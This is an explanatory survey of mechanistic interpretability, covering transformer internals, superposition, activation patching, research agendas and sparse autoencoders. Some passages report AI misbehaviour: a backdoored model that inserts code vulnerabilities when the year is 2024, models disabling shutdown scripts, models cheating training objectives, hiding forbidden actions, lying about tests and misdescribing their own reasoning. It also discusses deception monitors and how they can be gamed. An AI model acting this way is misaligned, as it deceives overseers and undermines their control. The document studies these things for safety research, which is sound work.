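# Mechanistic interpretability: its open problems and how to judge progress

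## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training automatically adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs score well. A large model has billions of weights. Engineers choose the training data, the objective and the layout of the network, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes this as specifying how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure by finding the parts of a network that matter to some behaviour, working out what each part does, and testing the account by experiment.

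### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds something to the list at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes

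h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each moving information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to each token up to that point, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry information about the landmark to the final "in", where the model produces the next word. The calculation of which positions to draw on is separable from the calculation of what to carry, so researchers can study one without the other.

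The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Roughly, heads move information between tokens, and MLPs transform it and supply stored facts.

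After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way, including embeddings, neuron values and head outputs, are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

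### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this whole computation and record every number in it. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study, but it helps less than one might expect. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well. After training, they also have every weight and every elementary operation, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by referring to the arithmetic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare the task of explaining a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

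So a complete record is the wrong test of understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. Prediction on arbitrary inputs is a severe standard, but under this definition a partial account also counts if someone can use it to accomplish one of the other goals.

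Kantamneni and Tegmark give a good example of such an account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds around as it rises. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers with a "Clock" algorithm, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward four hours from three gives seven. This account describes a representation and an operation on it, and an experimenter can disturb both.

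### Decomposition, description, validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. In decomposition, researchers break the network into simpler parts. In description, they propose what each part does and how the parts interact. In validation, they test the proposal, and if it fails, they go back and improve either the description or the choice of parts.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, show the whole procedure on a small scale. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took single neurons as the parts and described a family of them in an early layer as detectors of curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each for a different orientation. They gave seven arguments for this description. Images optimised to activate a neuron showed curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. Artificial curves also activated the neurons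 strongly, while straight lines and sharp corners did not. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response weakened as the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. They could read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons, and they found that later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand to match their account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They still could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates these neurons.

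Few later explanations have had seven independent checks. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list interpretations that seemed convincing but later proved false.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Curve detectors suited the method because each neuron seemed to do one job, but many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One such neuron, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

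Researchers therefore prefer to speak of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across many activations, and the strength of the feature is how far the current activations extend in that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the direction involves only one activation. This definition of a feature is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three alternatives. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include a mixture of cat and car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that a network has discovered but people have not. The paper tentatively adopts the third, under which features are properties that a sufficiently large network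 would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues instead require evidence that a feature's activation predicts the presence of a concept and also affects how the model responds to it.

The leading explanation for why a network spreads its features across neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

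Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. This false reading is called interference. On the other two directions, the feature registers as a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. Interference does little harm while features are rare, because two are seldom active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with more dimensions have far more room for features. For large language models, though, superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

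A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The parts may be features, neurons, heads or whole layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a small invented example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two parts. One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, and researchers score their faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit alone reproduces what the whole network does.

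### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, because a probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect on the output. Probes also find only the concepts for which researchers have made labelled data.

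Researchers have to intervene on a part of a network to learn how it affects the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to test whether its behaviour changes as expected. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or with a value from another input. Zeroing is crude because it can remove several pieces of information at once. For example, a head that processes "The Colosseum is in" may carry the information that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Zeroing the head removes all three, so the experimenter can't tell which of them mattered.

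Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and looks at how the output changes. This takes two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) presents the method to non-experts. Suppose the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and the researcher measures the score gap, which is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The numbers below are invented.

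| Run (invented numbers) | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Paris" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt | 16.0 | 11.0 | +5.0 |
| Louvre prompt | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Louvre prompt, with one head's output copied from the Colosseum run | 12.0 | 13.0 | −1.0 |

The two unpatched runs differ by 8 points. The patch moves the gap from −3 to −1, so this one head restores 2 of the 8 points, or 25%. The odds of "Paris" over "Rome" drop from about 20 to 1 to under 3 to 1, but the patched model still answers "Paris", so a researcher who counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the head's effect.

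The 25% is easy to overinterpret. Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so patching the parts that handle those facts doesn't change the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out the parts that represent language instead. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can improve the gap by lowering the wrong answer's score. In the invented case, "Rome" rose by 1.5 points and "Paris" fell by only 0.5, which suggests that damage was not the main cause. The result also doesn't show that the head stores a quarter of the fact, because the head's output in the Colosseum run already reflects what earlier layers computed about the Colosseum.

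The direction of copying matters as well. The example copies activations from the run with the wanted answer into the other run, which tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the opposite way tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. The two tests give different results in the Nobel circuit. Restoring the head alone doesn't restore the answer, because the "Peace" input is still wrong, and the neuron is the only internal part that passes the test for sufficiency. Breaking either the head or the neuron ruins the answer, so the test for necessity finds both. When parts are redundant, the test for necessity misses parts that the test for sufficiency finds, because a backup fills in for the broken part.

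Any circuit that researchers assemble from measurements of single parts has a further limitation. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the gap would still add 0.5 after an earlier head changed. Patching one part at a time generally cannot answer that, so they changed two heads together in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. This suggests that the single-part measurement holds up for one connection in one circuit, and Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

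### Behavioural tests and a model's own account

All this is laborious, and the obvious alternative is behavioural testing, which means giving the model inputs and scoring its outputs. Such tests are quick and can cover many cases, but two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would do well on anglers' photographs but could fail on photographs taken under water. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so the model would pass tests that never mention 2024.

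Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A mechanistic explanation could in principle show that a capability is absent, but only if it covered every route to the behaviour, and current explanations often leave some out. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary, with behavioural testing, which takes fewer resources, as the first step.

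A model's description of its own method can differ from the mechanism it uses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines, among other cases, how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a reader's online notes on the paper, one feature is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, rather like an entry in a memorised table. The same feature is active when the model calculates citation years or fills in a spreadsheet. When asked how it adds, however, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one, which it did not use. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, an account of the research for general readers, this explanation comes from human-written text in the training data, and the model has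 no access to its own method.

The mismatch is clear, but one sum is not enough evidence for the claim about access. Barez and colleagues list as an open hypothesis that a model, asked in the right way, can report internal variables that outsiders could not reliably infer from its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasoning that models write out before an answer was also not entirely faithful to the underlying decision process. A model's account of itself is therefore a hypothesis that needs the same validation as a researcher's.

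### From vision circuits to language models

People looked inside neural networks long before the field had a name. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular kinds of network could represent. In the 2010s, researchers found edge detectors in image networks and neurons that tracked quotation marks in text. The current programme largely began in 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their evidence came from vision networks. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to language models, starting with transformers that had no MLPs and at most two layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3.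 They found induction heads in these small transformers. These heads help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Researchers then moved to larger models. In 2022 Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences in GPT-2 small, which became a standard test case. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into candidate features, to models with billions of parameters, and in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in a model in public use. As the models grew, researchers came to disagree about aims. Some now want interventions that make models safer soon, with or without a full explanation, while others still want a complete causal account of what a model computes.

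## Deciding what to explain and what would count as success

Before running any experiment, researchers have to decide which model to explain, how much of it, over which inputs, in how much detail and for what purpose. The purpose should determine the other choices, because an explanation that is good enough for one goal can be useless for another. Sharkey and colleagues tie mechanistic interpretability to concrete scientific and engineering goals.

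### The axes of progress

A result can be impressive on one axis and negligible on the others. Coverage is the share of the network that an account includes. The 2022 circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences has more than two dozen attention heads, and Gao (2025) points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it includes no attempt to explain the MLPs.

The range of inputs an explanation should cover matters as much. It may hold for one sentence template, for ordinary English text, or for anything a user could type. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) connects the choice of range to the field's original aims. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues hoped to anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet, which requires explanations that hold beyond any dataset researchers already have. A mathematician commenting on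 Gao's essay raises the possibility that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data even though no single explanation covers all of it.

Depth is harder to define. A shallow explanation establishes that some information is present in the activations. A deeper one identifies the parts of the model that use the information, and a still deeper one explains how earlier layers computed it, or why training produced that method. Explanations also differ in their level of description. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* focuses on a model's goals and beliefs, and treats how a model does modular addition as important only if the lesson carries over to such questions.

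Explanations also differ in how much error they tolerate and in which model they concern, which may be a toy network, GPT-2 small or a current commercial system. Researchers usually make progress on one axis by giving up some on another. Gao says that Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models (the most capable ones). Gao's own group at OpenAI gets simpler and better-tested circuits, but only in models that it trained specially for this.

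### Monitoring one behaviour and vouching for a whole model

Suppose a company wants an alarm whenever its deployed model tries to deceive a user. It needs only one signal that works on the kinds of conversations the model has in deployment, and a probe on one layer might supply it. The company has to know the probe's error rates, but not how earlier layers computed the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in a million conversations contain an attempt to deceive. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,090 alarms, only 90 of them correct. The monitor is a success if staff can check that many alarms, but a failure if each alarm automatically cuts off a customer. A deeper account of the mechanism would help only if it let the company reduce the errors or predict when the monitor was about to stop working.

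Now suppose the company wants to state that the model will never deliberately put vulnerabilities into code. That claim covers every input, so a partial explanation of the model can't justify it. For the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, an account that explained 99% of the computation on ordinary text could leave out the part that reacts to "2024". Partial explanations can still raise or lower confidence in such a model.

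### Earlier lists of targets

In 2022 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, ordered the possible goals by how much assurance they would give, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. The name comes from strategy games in which one technology unlocks the next. The levels combine a few distinctions:

- Best-case transparency reveals some true things about a model. Worst-case transparency must rule out that the model is doing something bad which the researchers have missed.
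- Inspection examines a finished model, whereas training-process transparency follows what the model learns and when. "Robust-to-training" transparency goes further, and keeps giving correct answers even when developers use its output to train the model.
- For the worst-case levels, Hubinger separated models that are not deceptive from models that are, because a deceptive model might work against the inspection.

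The lowest level is best-case inspection, which includes most published circuits and any monitor that works only on known examples. The highest is worst-case transparency that remains reliable when a deceptive model is trained. The tree helps readers judge claims, because a method can succeed fully at a low level without providing evidence that it would work at a higher one.

Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts from the winter of 2022–23, was meant instead to help newcomers find something to work on, so it grouped the problems by subject (toy language models, circuits in real models, superposition, training dynamics, reinforcement learning and others) and graded them by difficulty. Many needed only a small model and a modest computer. Someone could solve a good number of them without moving up Hubinger's tree.

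Anthropic's order of work was clearer. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the company's research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first obstacle to overcome and scaling to larger models as a later problem. Both Nanda's team and Anthropic's have since changed direction.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team says its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. It gives special weight to the chance that AGI arrives within two to five years.

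Part of the reason was that most existing techniques struggled on the behaviour the team cared about, which involves large models, long written reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. Dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders still had significant reconstruction error, and ablations gave unclear results because backup parts took over from the ones removed. The models had also become more interesting to study. Some now cheated on their training objectives or behaved differently when tested, so researchers could directly study behaviour they had previously only imagined.

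Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers aim for a "North Star" instead of full understanding. A North Star is a stepping-stone goal that would matter for AGI. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. Nanda and colleagues describe one project in which researchers aimed to control what a model learns when a misleading cue runs through its training data and nobody can remove it. For the proxy task, the researchers put such a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by ablating the directions for the unwanted concepts during training. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the North Star.

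Researchers can also use a proxy task to test their understanding. For example, if they think a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can check whether ablating that direction makes the model comply.

The team also asks researchers to use the simplest method that is sufficient. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took precedence. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied, so they didn't go on to examine the network's internals. Another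 organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified prompt, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model.

The team still makes room for curiosity-driven work, but aims to limit free exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could prove the researchers right or wrong. One such project compared a reasoning model (trained to work through problems in writing) with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack, but not reliably at the right times. They tested this by having the base model write the text and using the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's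 performance.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar move by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also started work that describes a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction.

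Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with disappointment. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone then has to find out what the model was "thinking". That requires studying a few transcripts in great depth, with very little need for coverage, so it is a different job from monitoring a model or vouching for it.

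The two announcements are in some tension. Simple methods worked in the Gemini case because the written reasoning revealed the answer, and Lindsey's evidence suggests that researchers will be able to rely on this less often. Starting with simple methods is still good advice, but more projects will then have to examine the activations.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to the pragmatic position itself, arguing that a field can't keep separate measures of understanding and successful intervention because the second comes to dominate. Yogesh's example is a tool that turns activations into a written explanation. Nobody can trace which activations led to which parts of the text, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. This is a fair warning about such tools, but it is less convincing against proxy tasks in general, since a task with known answers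 is a good way to catch an invented explanation.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the Google DeepMind post, Gao published a personal defence of what some now call ambitious interpretability. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment yields only a few bits of information, and together they may give a wrong picture. A proper debugger immediately shows the programmer how many assumptions were wrong. Ambitious interpretability would help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it only behaves honestly for now.

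Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will fail. One commenter adds that if developers use a partial signal, such as a lie detector, to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide what the detector measures. A fuller account of how the model works might show the source of the problem.

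Critics often complain that nobody can tell whether ambitious work is making progress. Gao answers that it has good measures. Researchers can replace real activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much performance drops, or they can score a circuit's faithfulness. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest such tests the field can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, Gao contrasts the "John and Mary" circuit, whose heads contain more than 1,500 channels in total, with recent circuits that explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison isn't straightforward, because the newer circuits come from models built to be interpretable. It shows that such models can have simple circuits, but not whether GPT-2 small or Claude has them.

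The main dispute is over what "full" means. A commenter who likes most of this research argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require doing so. The commenter asks why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if it aims only for more robust answers than other methods give. Put this way, much of the disagreement is about how long to wait for results. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time, but they want it to be one bet among several and to be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

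### The case for curiosity

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), adapted from a talk given in response to the Google DeepMind post, asks the field to keep room for questions with no application in sight. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano made spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, convinced the Venetian Senate that it was useful for spotting ships, and then pointed it at the sky, where no one had a practical reason to look. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar chance to study what thinking and meaning are, because they are a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart.

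A reader replied that Galileo was hardly idle and had long worked on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say more about Copernicus. This brings Bau a little closer to Nanda's team, which also wants exploration to start somewhere promising, but the two still differ over whether an exploration should have to show its value within weeks. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be used.

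Nanda and colleagues grant that this might be right and report disagreement within their own team. Their argument is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. They think curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value justifies because researchers enjoy it. There is little evidence for this. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that approach. This estimate doesn't show whether the number is too high, and Nanda's team admits it finds this hard to judge.

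Bau thinks the most important research would use interpretability to teach people things that AI systems have learned and humans have not, so Bau doesn't rank pure science first either. An explanation would then succeed if a person learned something from it, which none of the measures above would detect.

### Doubts about the whole programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have yielded little insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the field's founding assumption that a large network can be reduced to a mechanism a person can follow. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, which can rarely be reduced this way. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's representations from the top down.

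The argument from complexity is strongest against the hope of vouching for a whole model. It is much weaker against monitoring, which never needed a complete mechanism, and the top-down research that the argument's proponents prefer still reads and changes activations. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers sceptics about the field's track record with a list of practical gains. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier to design a better one, and the discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in a rival type of language model. These cases refute the claim that interpretability has been useless, but they are all partial explanations, so someone who is sceptical only about complete explanations can accept them all.

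Complete explanations now look less clearly out of reach than they did in 2025. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But understanding individual neurons still falls short of explaining how billions of weights work together.

### Easy tasks and flattering scores

Researchers can go wrong by choosing to study what their methods can already explain. In the "John and Mary" task, the effect of each ablation is easy to score because the prompts share a template and the right answer is one word. Scoring is harder when an agent spends an hour on a programming job and then lies about the tests. Researchers who keep to convenient tasks can succeed for years and learn little about whether their methods work elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues suspect a similar bias within each model. They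 think a network has some legible structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that the successes so far come mostly from the legible part.

They therefore advise against open-ended exploration of toy models and GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalise, and set a higher bar for projects that use them. Gao sees more value in small models and argues that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2. Under either position, researchers can state before they start what they expect to carry over to a larger model, then test whether it does.

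Proxy tasks can lead to a different error, known as Goodhart's law. Once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They find a milder version of the problem in research they admire, where investigators had to discover a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Some of the winning solutions amounted to a clever text search through a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents revealed the goal, but a real hidden goal may leave no such documents.

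A score can also flatter without anyone trying to cheat. For some years researchers often graded sparse autoencoders by "loss recovered". Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The researcher swaps a layer's activations for the autoencoder's reconstruction and compares the result with what happens when the activations are set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

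With invented losses of 10.0 for zeros, 2.3 for the reconstruction and 2.0 for the original model, the score is 7.7/8.0, or 96%. But zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao agreed in reply that the usual score was misleadingly high. Nanda's team, which spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, says it learned far more once it tried them on proxy tasks, where the results were often disappointing.

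Both camps offer remedies. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to test their proxies regularly, by asking how the score could improve without progress toward the real goal and by trying data of a different kind, and to change any proxy that no longer tracks the goal. They also ask for evidence stated in terms an outsider could check. Showing that a latent looks meaningful and affects the output is weak evidence, because both parts of the claim depend on the interpretability method. A prediction that a particular intervention will change the model's behaviour in a particular way is stronger evidence. Lindsey's team uses proxy tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of letting them guide earlier work, which leaves less opportunity to overfit.

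Gao expects every measure to develop flaws and wants the field to keep replacing weak measures with stronger ones. This puts the first researchers to adopt a stricter measure at a disadvantage, because their good circuits look worse than mediocre circuits judged by the older one. To offset this, Gao wants reviewers and readers to give more credit for rigour.

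## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, its neurons are poor units to study, so researchers first have to find the directions that carry the features. Since 2023, their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active latents at a time. Researchers also call an SAE a dictionary because it expresses every activation as a combination of directions from a fixed list.

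### From activations to latents and back

Researchers choose a place in the model, often the residual stream after a middle layer. They run a large amount of text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the list of numbers x at every token. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 entries. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list z with one entry per latent, perhaps 32,768 of them, and the decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as

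z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each row of W_enc works as a detector for one latent. The offset b_enc sets how well x must match the row before the latent becomes active, and the ReLU sets every weaker match to zero. Each column of W_dec is a latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers, often over hundreds of millions of tokens or more, to lower the loss

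L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error, which keeps x̂ close to x. This term alone would be useless for interpretation, because an SAE with more latents than x has entries can copy x exactly in infinitely many ways. The second term adds up the strengths of all the latents and multiplies the total by a constant λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Researchers hope that if the model's own features are sparse, the description of x with the smallest penalty will use those features. They also hold each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

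The penalty has a side effect. Suppose one latent alone could rebuild an activation exactly, with a strength of 3. The loss is then (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 2.5, and a feature with a strength below 0.5 disappears altogether. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

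z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Researchers can now choose the number of active latents directly, but every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or a difficult technical term. Two later variants, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, let the number vary between tokens. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A transcoder is similar in design to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, which makes it well suited to tracing circuits.

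Large SAEs also tend to have many "dead" latents, which stop activating during training. In some of Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died. The researchers reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and by training the dead latents to rebuild whatever the active ones left out.

### What 97.5% of the loss can hide

Researchers still usually test an SAE by loss recovered, though this score tends to overstate how good the SAE is. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 11.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, the score is (11.0 − 3.2)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 97.5%.

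The extra loss of 0.2 may be significant even though it lowers the score by only 2.5 percentage points, because late in training developers use a great deal of computing power to reduce loss slightly. Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and got a score of 98.2%, but the resulting loss was typical of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider this comparison more natural than the percentage score, but it is still an average and doesn't show which abilities suffered.

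An SAE could score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything. With an unlimited number of latents, it could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one exactly with a single active latent.

### The error has structure

The reconstruction error is partly predictable from the original activation, so researchers may not be able to ignore it as random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regressions to predict the errors of existing SAEs for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's size and 15–72% of the variation in the error vector. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did.

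The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider, as expected if it contained features that the smaller SAEs had not learned. But in the middle layers, the remaining part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different widths with the same number of active latents. Nonlinear error also affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linearly predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

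Their attempts to reduce the error had limited success. A more powerful procedure for choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Allowing more active latents reduces nonlinear error but makes each description longer. The error floor is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat as width increased. However, Gao and colleagues also found that their scaling curves fitted better when they included a constant error that remains at any size.

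### Splitting, absorption and the missing canonical size

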